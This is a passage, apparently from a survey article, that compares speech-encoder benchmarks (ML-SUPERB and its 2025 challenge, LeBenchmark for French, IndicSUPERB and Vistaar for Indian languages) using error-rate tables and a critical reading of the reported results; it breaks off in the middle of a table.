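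NWHC1 won the remaining leaderboard, for the hidden data with one hour of training speech. Its developers replaced the last three layers of an existing encoder with copies of its layers 17 to 19, because the last layers held less information about the words. Shi and colleagues describe the original encoder as MMS-300M. If so, the improvement was large. But they also list NWHC1's pretraining data as 400,000 hours in 128 languages, which matches XLS-R, and NWHC1's scores are close to XLS-R's. If XLS-R was the starting point, the change improved recognition by at most half a point.

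Two other versions of CV-HuBERT, which produce a vector every 40 or 80 milliseconds instead of every 20, show how the fixed prediction head can affect the results. Their error rates on the public data were 52.0% and 70.7%, compared with 59.3% for filterbanks. The head halves the number of vectors, leaving the 80-millisecond version with about six per second. CTC cannot output more characters than it has time steps, and people often speak faster than six characters a second. This probably explains much of the failure, so these scores are a poor measure of the encoders' quality.

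### ML-SUPERB 2.0

In *ML-SUPERB 2.0*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrected errors in the data, which left 142 languages, and kept only the task of identifying the language and transcribing the speech together. They also tried larger heads, fine-tuning and other ways of adapting the encoder, instead of relying on a single small head, and limited most set-ups to 100 million trainable parameters.

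Most of the experiments used XLS-R and MMS, each with about 300 million parameters. The table gives character error rates in selected set-ups.

| Set-up | XLS-R, ordinary languages | MMS, ordinary languages | XLS-R, five-utterance languages | MMS, five-utterance languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original small head | 24.8 | 24.7 | 34.4 | 31.0 |
| Frozen, 24-layer Transformer head | 20.7 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
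| Frozen, 12-layer E-Branchformer head | 18.2 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning layers 9–14 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 31.3 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 15.8 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 |

The E-Branchformer is a Transformer variant that adds a second branch for local patterns in the sound. XLS-R and MMS perform equally well in ordinary languages with the original head. XLS-R leads by about two points with the E-Branchformer head, and MMS leads by three points when only the middle layers are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning every layer puts XLS-R almost 12 points ahead, probably because of a poor training run for MMS. When Shi and colleagues added a decoder that writes the transcript character by character, fully fine-tuned MMS reached 15.9%.

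Larger heads and fine-tuning helped the five-utterance languages much less. Whisper's frozen encoder with a large head had the lowest error rate for them, 27.4%. Whisper's encoder also did well in ordinary languages (21.0%), but the full OWSM model, with its original decoder, did badly, at 40.0%.

Another way to adapt an encoder is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. In ML-SUPERB 2.0, LoRA did almost the same as the large Transformer head alone, with error rates of 20.3% and 20.7% respectively for XLS-R. However, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Multilingual Speech Models on ML-SUPERB 2.0* that LoRA was the best of several methods for the larger MMS-1B. LoRA with a one-layer head had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 22.3% for the frozen encoder with a two-layer head. A 12-layer head with about 260 million parameters on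 the frozen encoder raised the error rate to 27.9%, probably because it overfitted the training speech.

ML-SUPERB 2.0 also reports how much results vary between languages. It averages the error rate over each language's datasets and then over languages, and gives the standard deviation and the worst language's error rate. For MMS with fine-tuned middle layers, the average was 15.5%, the standard deviation 10.3 points and the worst language's error rate 62.7%. The worst language was usually Lao or Min Nan Chinese.

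Results for a single language can also depend heavily on the dataset. One system's error rate for Urdu was 21.8% on Common Voice and 56.9% on FLEURS. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the system wrote Urdu in the wrong script, as the FLEURS baseline had done.

### The 2025 challenge

The next competition, held for the Interspeech 2025 conference, compared complete systems instead of frozen encoders. Entrants could use almost any data and any pretrained model that ran on the organizers' server without an internet connection. They uploaded their models and code to the evaluation platform DynaBench, which ran the models on hidden recordings and returned only the scores, making it much harder to tune a system to the test.

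Chen and colleagues built the hidden test from ten minutes of speech for each of 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. They often had to decide what counted as a language and how to write it. They removed Norwegian because its two written standards do not correspond clearly to spoken dialects and some datasets did not record which standard they used. Serbian was in Latin script in FLEURS and in Cyrillic in Common Voice. They merged Tagalog and Filipino because the source datasets did not separate them.

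ML-SUPERB's *challenge overview* describes a program that cleans up text before scoring by removing punctuation, ignoring capital letters, and removing spaces in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. If a speaker says "I'll be going to the CMU campus" and a system writes "ill be going to the see them you campus", the character error rate is about 47% before this clean-up and 33% after it.

The final ranking averages each system's ranks on six metrics, so that a metric with a wide range of values cannot dominate. Three teams submitted five systems, and all five ranked above the organizers' self-supervised baselines. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Alumäe and Fedorchenko, 2025) describes the winning system, which came from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). The table compares the winning system with XEUS, the best self-supervised baseline, and with Whisper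 Large, which the organizers used without further training.

| Metric | XEUS | Whisper | TalTech | TalTech's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification ↑ | 76.4 | 42.3 | 86.8 | 1 |
| Character error rate ↓ | 40.2 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation across languages ↓ | 25.2 | 41.0 | 23.9 | 5 |
| Error rate in the 15 worst languages ↓ | 82.5 | 122.9 | 82.5 | 4 |
| Language identification, accents and dialects ↑ | 33.6 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 1 |
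| Character error rate, accents and dialects ↓ | 68.7 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 2 |

TalTech's average rank is (1 + 1 + 5 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 6, or about 2.3. Its lead comes from average performance, because it makes as many errors in its 15 worst languages as XEUS does in XEUS's 15 worst. The standard deviation is a weak measure of fairness by itself. XLSR-53 had the lowest of any baseline, 19.4, but its average error rate was 51.9%, so the low deviation reflects poor results in most languages.

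The published scores do not fully agree. Chen and colleagues report that the best submission on each metric beat XEUS by 12.4 points in language identification and 19.3 points in character error rate, which implies scores of 88.8% and 20.9%. Alumäe and Fedorchenko give the top scores as 86.8% and 27.4%. Figures in both papers imply the same score, 56.6%, for identifying the language of dialect speech.

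The winning system first identifies the language, then sends the recording to whichever of three recognition models had worked best for that language. It combines two identification methods. One is a classifier on top of a frozen speech encoder. The other converts the audio into Latin letters and checks how well the result fits a small language model for each language. These language models need only text to train. On the development data, the classifier was right 85.3% of the time, the letter method 70.7%, and the two together 89.9%.

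Choosing the wrong language makes transcription less accurate. The system's character error rate on the development data was 7.9% when the researchers gave it the correct language and 11.7% when it had to identify the language itself.

**Extra data for rare languages.** Wang and colleagues' system came second. They fine-tuned 12 middle layers of MMS-1B and tried adding about 2,100 transcribed Common Voice utterances per language for some 20 weak languages, including some that had only five utterances. They also tried training the encoder to predict the language. The table shows results on the development data.

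| Training | Language identification, five-utterance languages ↑ | Character error, five-utterance languages ↓ | Language identification, dialects ↑ | Character error, dialects ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data | 2.4 | 24.6 | 68.4 | 34.5 |
| With the language signal | 6.1 | 27.9 | 66.2 | 30.3 |
| With extra speech | 40.0 | 15.2 | 63.9 | 34.3 |
| With both | 40.7 | 15.1 | 74.2 | 31.5 |

The extra speech accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the five-utterance languages, while dialect results improved only with the language signal. ML-SUPERB also uses recordings from Common Voice, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of speech as the test data.

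The systems did much worse on the hidden recordings than on the development data. The table shows both sets of scores for TalTech's system and the organizers' baseline, a frozen MMS-1B with a small head. The baseline's development scores come from Wang and colleagues' rerun.

| Metric | TalTech, development | TalTech, hidden | MMS-1B, development | MMS-1B, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification ↑ | 89.9 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
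| Character error rate ↓ | 11.7 | 27.4 | 22.3 | 57.1 |
| Language identification, dialects ↑ | 84.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 40.4 |
| Character error rate, dialects ↓ | 18.5 | 50.0 | 32.7 | 65.9 |

The hidden test has ten languages that are missing from the development data, but these alone cannot explain the rise in character error. They would need an average error rate of about 245% to raise TalTech's average from 11.7% to 27.4%. The dialect scores are easier to explain, because the hidden test has 93 accents and dialects from 13 collections, compared with 56 from nine in the development data. Whatever the cause, scores on the development data are a poor guide to performance on new recordings.

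### Accents and dialects

Whisper had an error rate of 44.3% on accents and dialects, compared with 50.0% for the winning system, even though it wasn't trained on the challenge's data. The best submission on this metric had an error rate of about 38.5%, judging by its reported lead over XEUS. The encoders with heads trained on the public ML-SUPERB data all had error rates above 65%.

Part of Whisper's advantage may come from which languages the dialects belong to. Chen and colleagues separated the languages that Whisper had trained on from the others. On the dialect test, its error rate was 28.0% for the languages it had trained on and 59.9% for the others. On the standard test, the rates were 40.7% and 76.2%, so Whisper did better on the dialect recordings in both groups. Because the two tests cover different mixes of languages, comparing their scores does not show how much accuracy a system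 loses when a speaker uses a dialect. Measuring that would take recordings of standard and dialect speakers saying the same things under the same conditions.

The winning system most often mislabelled German dialect recordings as Luxembourgish or Dutch, both close relatives of German. Such a mistake counts as an identification error and may also send the recording to the wrong recognition model. The system also mislabelled some Greek as Highland Puebla Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, and some Arabic as Northeastern Thai. Alumäe and Fedorchenko suspect that the training recordings for those two languages, which they had collected from the web, were of poor quality.

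The challenge does not require systems to identify the dialect, and its final ranking uses one average over all 93 varieties. A system could therefore rank well and still perform poorly for speakers of a particular variety.

Most other evaluations give even less information. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) examined the tests used by the developers of 16 prominent speech recognizers over four years. Only 7 of 24 benchmark families accounted for several varieties of English, while mainstream American English was always included. Tests with a range of accents also tended to cover fewer situations, often only sentences read aloud. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) calls the lack of dialect testing the most critical gap in evaluations of language models that accept speech. It tests whether such models understand speech in more than 100 languages and dialects. ML-SUPERB left out speech understanding to cover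 its many languages.

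## LeBenchmark: a French suite with its own models

ML-SUPERB tests many languages with little training speech for each. LeBenchmark covers only French, but its tasks range from transcription to grammar. It also comes with its own encoders, trained on documented collections of French speech, so its developers can measure what an encoder gains from training on a single language.

Evain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *LeBenchmark*, with four encoders and four tasks. They expanded it to seven encoders in *Task Agnostic and Task Specific Self-Supervised Learning from Speech with LeBenchmark*. In *LeBenchmark 2.0*, Parcollet, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) expanded it to ten encoders and six tasks. They object that SUPERB does not specify the pretraining data. PASE+ was trained on 100 hours of speech and HuBERT on 60,000, so comparing them can show which encoder is better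 but not which training method is better. With LeBenchmark's recordings, other researchers can train a new kind of encoder on the same speech.

### The French recordings and the encoders

Each collection contains the previous one. The table gives hours of speech.

| Collection | Total | Read aloud | Broadcast | Parliament speeches | Spontaneous | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1,097 | 1,097 | – | – | – | – |
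| 2.7K | 2,723 | 1,097 | 1,626 | – | – | – |
| 3K | 2,933 | 1,115 | 1,626 | – | 123 | 67 |
| 7K | 7,739 | 1,135 | 1,626 | 4,744 | 165 | 67 |
| 14K | 14,549 | 7,834 | 1,737 | 4,744 | 165 | 67 |

The last step nearly doubled the total, almost entirely by adding audiobooks. *Audiocite.net* describes these recordings, which contain about 6,700 hours of speech from 130 readers. Spontaneous speech makes up 4% of the 3K collection but only 1% of the 14K one.

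Women account for 53% of the speech in the 1K collection. Among speech with a known gender, their share is 36% in the 3K collection and 31% in the 14K collection, where nearly half of the speech has no gender label. Evain and colleagues still found lower word error rates for women than for men in all their recognition systems. Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (2022) trained separate encoders to study the effect of gender further in *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-Supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*.

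All ten encoders use the wav2vec 2.0 design, in four sizes: light (26 million parameters), base (90 million), large (330 million) and xlarge (965 million). Names such as 7K-large combine the collection and the size. Parcollet and colleagues chose one design because training several from scratch would have exceeded their computing budget.

### Six tasks, some frozen and some fine-tuned

| Task | Recordings | Training speech | Metric | Encoder |
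|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Common Voice (sentences read aloud), ETAPE (TV and radio) | 428 hours, 22 hours | Word error rate ↓ | Fine-tuned |
| Spoken language understanding | MEDIA (hotel bookings) | 41.5 hours | Concept error rate ↓ | Frozen |
| Translation from French | TEDx talks into English, Spanish and Portuguese | 50, 38 and 25 hours | BLEU ↑ | Both |
| Translation from French | CoVoST 2 into English | 302 hours | BLEU ↑ | Fine-tuned |
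| Emotion recognition | AlloSat (call centres), RECOLA (laboratory conversations) | 15 hours, 45 minutes | CCC ↑ | Frozen |
| Emotion recognition | THERADIA (older people using a virtual assistant) | 1,110 utterances | CCC ↑ | Both |
| Speaker verification | Fabiole (130 French men) | Over 250 hours of other broadcasts | Equal error rate ↓ | Frozen |
| Syntax | CEFC-ORFEO (everyday conversations) | Not comparable | Labelled attachment score ↑ | Both |

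In MEDIA, 250 people booked hotels by talking to what they believed was a machine but was actually a hidden person. For "two double rooms", a system should output the concepts room-number and room-type. The concept error rate is calculated like the word error rate, but with concepts in place of words.

The emotion tasks ask for a number, such as a caller's satisfaction at each moment. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) compares these numbers with human ratings:

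CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of ratings + (difference in means)²)

CCC is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers. Predictions that are always exactly one point above the ratings have a CCC of 0.67 if the ratings have a variance of 1, although their ordinary correlation with the ratings is 1.

In the syntax task, the system transcribes a conversation and works out its grammar at the same time. The labelled attachment score is the share of words that the system links to the right word with the right grammatical relation, such as subject.

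Most of the frozen tests use only the encoder's penultimate layer. Speaker verification uses a weighted sum of all layers, as SUPERB does.

In the first paper, Evain and colleagues found that a frozen French encoder did not always beat filterbank features. In an end-to-end recognizer on Common Voice, the word error rate was 23.40% with filterbanks and 24.06% with the frozen encoder. Filterbanks also did better at translation with 180 hours of training speech, scoring 22.66 BLEU to the encoder's 19.35. The encoder helped on the TEDx talks, which have far less training speech. When the team later fine-tuned the 3K-large encoder, its error rate on Common Voice fell to 9.75%, compared with 20.59% for the filterbank system in the same later paper. Parcollet and colleagues therefore dropped frozen encoders from the recognition task.

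### French against multilingual encoders

The next table compares two pairs of encoders of equal size, using Parcollet and colleagues' test scores. XLSR-53 was trained on 53 languages and XLS-R on 128, and both sets include French.

| Test | 14K-large | XLSR-53 | 14K-xlarge | XLS-R xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings, frozen (concept error) ↓ | 14.43 | 17.16 | 14.43 | 29.07 |
| Speaker verification, frozen (error) ↓ | 3.54 | 6.68 | 2.90 | 6.67 |
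| Callers' satisfaction, frozen (CCC) ↑ | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| TEDx into English, frozen (BLEU) ↑ | 18.97 | 6.75 | 18.35 | 13.88 |
| TEDx into English, fine-tuned (BLEU) ↑ | 23.1 | 12.5 | 24.4 | 22.7 |
| CoVoST 2 into English, fine-tuned (BLEU) ↑ | 31.7 | 29.6 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Syntax, fine-tuned (attachment score) ↑ | 56.45 | 54.69 | 54.61 | failed |

The French encoder does better in every pairing, although XLS-R was trained on about 30 times as much speech as 14K-xlarge. One result looks like an accident, because XLS-R's concept error rate rose from 18.57% on the development data to 29.07% on the test data, a jump that no other encoder showed.

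Fine-tuning removes much of the advantage of French pretraining, which therefore matters most when the encoder cannot be adapted. In translation into English, the French xlarge encoder leads XLS-R by 4.5 BLEU points when both are frozen and by 1.7 when both are fine-tuned. Evain and colleagues had seen a larger effect with XLSR-53. Frozen, it scored 0.52 BLEU on translation into Spanish, compared with 18.24 for 7K-large. After fine-tuning on French transcripts of the talks, XLSR-53 scored 21.14 and 7K-large scored 21.57.

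Parcollet and colleagues conclude that their encoders outperform the multilingual ones in all scenarios. This is true of the best French encoder on each task, but they had ten French encoders to choose from and only two multilingual ones. Individual French encoders sometimes lose to a multilingual one, as 14K-large does to XLS-R on CoVoST 2. The 2.0 paper reports no speech recognition scores for multilingual encoders, so the evidence on that task is the 2021 result for XLSR-53, whose word error rate on Common Voice was 19.40% after fine-tuning.

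The French 1K-large and an English wav2vec 2.0 Large are the closest match for separating the effect of language from that of the amount and style of speech, since each was trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The table shows results from 2021 with the pretrained models frozen.

| Test | English, 960 hours | French, 1K-large | French, 3K-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV and radio (word error) ↓ | 40.31 | 40.69 | 33.46 |
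| Hotel bookings (concept error) ↓ | 25.26 | 20.66 | 15.95 |
| TEDx into English (BLEU) ↑ | 3.56 | 14.46 | 18.00 |

French pretraining helped greatly with translation and clearly with hotel bookings, though among base models the English one did better on bookings (20.84% error against 23.27%). French pretraining alone did not improve broadcast recognition. The improvement came with the 3K collection, more than half of which is radio speech like that in the test. The 3K encoder also trained for 500,000 updates instead of 200,000, so the extra speech may not explain all of the improvement.

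Studies of other encoders suggest the same. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), an encoder pretrained only on Dutch captured Dutch sounds and words better than encoders pretrained on a similar amount of English or a larger amount of multilingual speech. It also did better at speech recognition.

De Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026), in *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, trained HuBERT encoders on English and French. With the same total amount of speech, the multilingual encoders performed worse than the monolingual ones. The gap shrank, and closed on some measures, when pretraining used an extra classifier or separate sound clusters for each language to help the encoder tell the languages apart. Some of the loss in performance from mixing languages may therefore be avoidable.

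### More hours or more parameters

| Encoder | Common Voice (word error) ↓ | ETAPE (word error) ↓ | Syntax ↑ | Speaker verification (error) ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K-large | 11.21 | 30.58 | 53.48 | 6.75 |
| 3K-large | 9.27 | 24.21 | 55.11 | 5.06 |
| 7K-large | 9.39 | 23.46 | 56.94 | 5.23 |
| 14K-large | 9.83 | 26.03 | 56.45 | 3.54 |
| 14K-xlarge | 9.83 | 24.67 | 54.61 | 2.90 |

Speaker verification improved with the 14K collection and again with the xlarge model. Speech recognition stopped improving after 3,000 to 7,000 hours, and on ETAPE the 14K-large encoder was 2.6 points worse than 7K-large. Parcollet and colleagues suspect that adding read speech stops helping beyond a certain amount. For syntax, they suggest that the 7K collection has a better balance of speaking styles. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the 14K encoders also trained for twice as many updates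 and with different software, although 7K-large performed the same when retrained with the new software.

A small model sometimes did as well as larger ones. The 14K-light encoder had a word error rate of 59.82% on ETAPE, but its average score on THERADIA's emotions was the highest of all the frozen encoders (0.241, against 0.237 for 14K-xlarge). After fine-tuning, 1K-large scored highest on that dataset, at 0.319. Differences this small mean little because scores varied by more than 0.1 around each average.

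The 1K-, 3K- and 7K-large encoders failed on some tests when frozen. In predicting callers' satisfaction, 7K-large scored 0.050, far below filterbanks (0.413), and in the syntax task it got 99.8% of words wrong. Parcollet and colleagues do not know why. Using only the penultimate layer may have contributed, since 7K-large worked in speaker verification, which used a weighted sum of layers. But 7K-large was also the best encoder in frozen translation, which used only the penultimate layer.

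### Energy and carbon

Parcollet and colleagues estimated the electricity used and carbon dioxide emitted in training each encoder. They calculated emissions at 52 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the rate for France, where most electricity is nuclear.

| Encoder | Processor-hours | Energy (kWh) | Carbon dioxide (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3K-large | 10,912 | 1,818 | 95 |
| 7K-base | 7,872 | 1,535 | 80 |
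| 7K-large | 13,504 | 4,501 | 234 |
| 14K-large | 27,904 | 8,371 | 435 |
| 14K-xlarge | 54,600 | 16,511 | 859 |

The emissions could be four to eight times higher on a grid that relies on gas and oil. The estimates cover pretraining but not the many fine-tuning runs.

The energy figures are hard to compare across models. The supercomputer's operators send its waste heat to nearby buildings, and the team accounts for this saving by multiplying energy use by 0.65. The reported figures give 0.195 kilowatt-hours per processor-hour for 7K-base and 0.3 for 14K-large, on the same type of processor. Since 0.195 is exactly 65% of 0.3, the team may have applied the reduction to some models and not others. Processor-hours are a safer basis for comparison, although 14K-xlarge ran on a newer, more powerful type of processor.

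Going from 14K-large to 14K-xlarge doubled energy use. It improved TEDx translation into English by 1.3 BLEU points but gave no improvement on Common Voice. The larger encoder is also slower, taking about 3.4 seconds to process a 15-second clip on an ordinary eight-core processor, compared with 1.4 seconds for 14K-large.

### Newer French encoders and tests

LeBenchmark ranks only encoders of one design, trained by the team that also chose the tests. The team left out Whisper because its training data are not public and might include the test recordings. An encoder's rank on LeBenchmark also does not establish its rank on SUPERB or ML-SUPERB, which use different languages, recordings and prediction heads.

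In *Pantagruel*, Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) used LeBenchmark to test encoders trained with data2vec 2.0 instead of wav2vec 2.0. They trained one on LeBenchmark's 14,000 hours and another on those hours plus 100,000 from the French national broadcasting archive (INA).

| Test | LeBenchmark 14K-large | Pantagruel, 14,000 hours | Pantagruel, 114,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (word error) ↓ | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
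| ETAPE (word error) ↓ | 26.03 | 19.77 | 19.09 |
| Children aged 3 to 6 (word error) ↓ | 41.23 | 39.34 | 37.48 |
| Names in broadcasts (entity error) ↓ | 55.30 | 48.14 | 44.68 |
| Hotel bookings (concept error) ↓ | 12.6 | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| TEDx into English (BLEU) ↑ | 23.1 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Callers' satisfaction (CCC) ↑ | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the same amount of French speech, the newer method did better on every test, though the difference on hotel bookings is within the variation between runs. Its lead on ETAPE is partly due to 14K-large's weakness there, since 7K-large scored 22.83% in the same comparison. On children's speech and translation, training on eight times as much speech helped about as much as the new method had. On names in broadcasts it helped about half as much, and on the other four tests it made little difference.

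The INA's researchers also compared 1,000-hour collections. In *Effets de la sélection des données pour l'apprentissage de modèles autosupervisés audio* (2026), Pelloin, Bekkali and colleagues tested base-size encoders on transcribing French broadcasts. LeBenchmark's 1K-base had a word error rate of 31.4%, and the data2vec 2.0 encoder trained on audiobooks had 16.7%. The same data2vec 2.0 design had 15.3% when trained on randomly chosen broadcasts and 14.4% when broadcasts with music were left out. Training on equal shares of men's and women's speech narrowed the relative gap between their error rates on three of four test collections, but by less than 2.5 points.

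*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) reuses older French recordings, from MEDIA and a collection of telephone calls, to test spoken dialogue models, which LeBenchmark does not cover. The LeBenchmark project page lists only the four tasks from 2021 and mentions a planned leaderboard.

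## IndicSUPERB: a suite for Indian languages

*IndicSUPERB* (Javed, Bhogale and colleagues, 2022) tests 12 Indian languages on six tasks, most of them from SUPERB. By comparison, ML-SUPERB tests many languages on two tasks, and LeBenchmark tests only French on six. India's constitution recognizes 22 languages, but the IndicSUPERB budget covered only Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Most earlier Indian speech datasets supported only speech recognition, so the team made its own recordings.

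### The Kathbath recordings

The collection, Kathbath, has 1,684 hours of speech by 1,218 people from 203 districts. The speakers read aloud sentences of 8 to 15 words from Indian websites. Javed and colleagues chose reading because it is cheaper than unscripted talk and because many people can say only a few words on a topic without a script.

Participants recorded themselves with Karya, an Android app that works offline. A second person rated each recording from 0 to 2 for accuracy, volume and freedom from background noise, and only recordings with full marks on all three entered the main collection. At first the checkers rejected nearly 60% of the recordings, mostly for misreadings and noise. The rejection rate fell after the team asked speakers to practise each sentence and to record at night.

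Training speech ranges from 74 hours for Urdu to 172 for Marathi and Tamil. The number of training speakers varies more, from 17 for Malayalam to 185 for Sanskrit.

### Six tasks, with familiar and new speakers

| Task | Data | Metric | New speakers tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Kathbath | Word error rate ↓ | Yes |
| Language identification | Kathbath, 12 languages pooled | Accuracy ↑ | Yes |
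| Speaker identification | Kathbath, one language or all 12 | Accuracy ↑ | No |
| Speaker verification | Kathbath, 50,000 pairs per test set | Equal error rate ↓ | Yes |
| Query by example | 50 spoken names and about 1,000 sentences per language | MTWV ↑ | No |
| Keyword spotting | Up to 50 common command words per language, none for Sanskrit | Accuracy ↑ | No |

For most languages, Javed and colleagues set aside three hours of test speech by ten men and ten women who appear nowhere else in the data. Another five hours of test speech come from speakers who also appear in the training data. No sentence occurs twice in Kathbath, so these speakers read sentences in the test that are not in the training data.

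A second pair of test sets uses recordings that failed the quality check but scored at least 1 on every criterion. Javed and colleagues call these sets noisy, but they can also include recordings that are too quiet or in which the speaker strayed from the text. A correct transcription of a misread word may therefore count as an error.

For speech recognition, the team fine-tuned the encoder. For the other tasks, it followed SUPERB's procedure with the S3PRL toolkit.

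### IndicWav2Vec, XLS-R and filterbanks

Javed and colleagues compared filterbank features with two encoders, IndicWav2Vec and XLS-R. IndicWav2Vec specializes in Indian languages. *Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) describes its training, which started from the English wav2vec 2.0 and continued on 17,314 hours of YouTube videos and government radio in 40 languages. XLS-R, the best encoder in the first ML-SUPERB comparison, was trained on far more speech, including 11 of the 12 languages in IndicSUPERB. The table gives averages for the clean test sets, with no filterbank result for speech recognition.

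| Task | Speakers | Filterbanks | IndicWav2Vec | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification ↑ | Familiar | 27.0 | 98.2 | 94.4 |
| Language identification ↑ | New | 14.1 | 90.8 | 80.0 |
| Speaker identification, one language ↑ | Familiar | 77.2 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Speaker identification, all languages ↑ | Familiar | 36.8 | 79.3 | 70.7 |
| Speaker verification (error) ↓ | Familiar | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
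| Speaker verification (error) ↓ | New | 11.2 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Keyword spotting ↑ | – | 21.5 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Query by example (MTWV) ↑ | – | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Speech recognition (error) ↓ | Familiar | – | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| Speech recognition (error) ↓ | New | – | 22.3 | 23.9 |

IndicWav2Vec's clearest advantage is in language identification, where it leads XLS-R by 10.8 points on new speakers. Both encoders did much better on speakers heard in training, probably because each person in Kathbath recorded only one language. A head can then identify the language by recognizing the speaker, so the scores on new speakers are a better measure of language identification.

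The two encoders score nearly the same on keyword spotting. On query by example, both score so close to zero that the difference between them means little.

XLS-R was better than IndicWav2Vec at verifying new speakers. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the greater number and variety of voices in its pretraining. But filterbanks had a lower average error rate than either encoder and beat both in seven of the 12 languages, whereas in SUPERB the strongest encoders beat filterbanks at this task.

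The small number of training speakers may explain why, since the verification head can learn details of those few voices that do not help with others. The filterbanks' lead over IndicWav2Vec was largest in the two languages with the fewest training speakers, at 10.6 points for Malayalam (17 speakers) and 10.2 for Odia (26). In Tamil, with 138 speakers, it was 0.9 points. Bengali fits the pattern less well, with a gap of 3.3 points despite having only 28 speakers.

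### A language model matters more than the encoder

In speech recognition on new speakers, IndicWav2Vec had an error rate of 22.3%, compared with 23.9% for XLS-R. Adding a language model to help choose the words cut these rates to 13.1% and 13.5%. When Javed and colleagues trained one recognizer for all 12 languages instead of one for each, XLS-R had the lower error rate with the language model (14.3% against 15.2%).

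The scores with a language model may be too good. Javed and colleagues trained the model on "all the sentences from IndicCorp", which also supplied Kathbath's sentences, and do not describe removing the test sentences first. The scores without a language model are a safer measure of how well the encoders work on new text.

Training on Kathbath as well as the existing public recordings cut IndicWav2Vec's average error rate on three older collections from 16.2% to 14.7%, although the error rate rose slightly for Odia and for Tamil on one of the collections.

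The test sets have equal amounts of men's and women's speech, so they can be used to measure the effect of unbalanced training data. The Hindi training data has 95 hours of women's speech and 42 of men's, and the error rate was 5.8% for women and 10.9% for men. In Tamil the error rate was 16.7% for women and 7.1% for men, although the training data has more hours of women's speech (92 against 80). Only 32 of the Tamil training speakers were women, compared with 106 men. Javed and colleagues conclude that the number of speakers matters as well as the number of hours. The test sets have only about ten speakers of each sex per language, so a few unusual voices could also cause such gaps.

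### Language identification in 2026

In *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives*, Basu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of language identification. They trained classifiers on 42 languages from Vaani, a collection of spontaneous Indian speech, and tested them on other Vaani speakers, 13 FLEURS languages and 11 Kathbath languages. The two encoders were Whisper Medium's and a FastConformer trained on more than 60 Indian languages.

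| Encoder | Vaani | FLEURS | Kathbath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, frozen | 56.0 | 61.9 | 57.7 |
| Whisper, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 72.7 | 68.3 |
| FastConformer, frozen | 67.4 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| FastConformer, fine-tuned | 67.6 | 89.9 | 87.4 |

Training on Indian languages again gave a large advantage, this time with a classifier that had not been trained on Kathbath recordings. Fine-tuning made FastConformer worse on the two outside collections, probably because it overfit to Vaani.

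However, a general model, Meta's ready-made MMS language identifier, can match it, scoring 91.3% on Kathbath and 95.1% on FLEURS. But MMS supports only 30 of the 42 languages, and it scored 33.7% on Vaani. Both encoders that Basu and colleagues trained confused Hindi and Urdu more than any other pair, and the FLEURS baseline had also confused the two.

### What IndicSUPERB leaves out

IndicSUPERB keeps five of SUPERB's original ten tasks and adds language identification. It drops phoneme recognition, diarization, emotion recognition, intent classification and slot filling, and it includes none of the translation or audio-generation tasks that SUPERB added in 2022. Javed and colleagues call their six tasks "speech language understanding", but none of them requires a system to interpret the meaning of a sentence.

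Separate datasets cover some of these gaps. The survey *BhashaSutra* (2026) lists Rasa for expressive speech synthesis in Assamese, Bengali and Tamil, IndicST for speech translation, and Skit-S2I for recognizing what bank customers want, though only in Indian-accented English. Unlike SUPERB, these datasets do not share one set of rules for comparing encoders across tasks.

### Vistaar: 59 tests of speech recognition

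Kathbath's recognition test covers only read sentences. *Vistaar* (Bhogale, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) combines it with other public collections, giving 59 pairs of language and test set. The additions include studio recordings, Common Voice, phone calls from a rural service called Gram Vaani, and Kathbath-Hard, which is Kathbath with background sounds added by computer.

Rankings of speech recognizers can change greatly with the test used. Bhogale and colleagues ranked 14 recognizers on each collection. The rankings on Common Voice and on the studio recordings had a correlation of −0.26, so a system's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other.

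They also fine-tuned Whisper Medium separately for each of the 12 languages, on 10,736 hours of speech from 13 public datasets. The resulting IndicWhisper models had the lowest error rate on 39 of the 59 tests. The table shows word error rates for five of the collections, averaged over their languages.

| Test | Google's commercial service | IndicWav2Vec | IndicWhisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathbath | 40.5 | 22.3 | 22.2 |
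| Kathbath-Hard | 42.4 | 26.9 | 25.3 |
| FLEURS | 39.9 | 30.2 | 22.0 |
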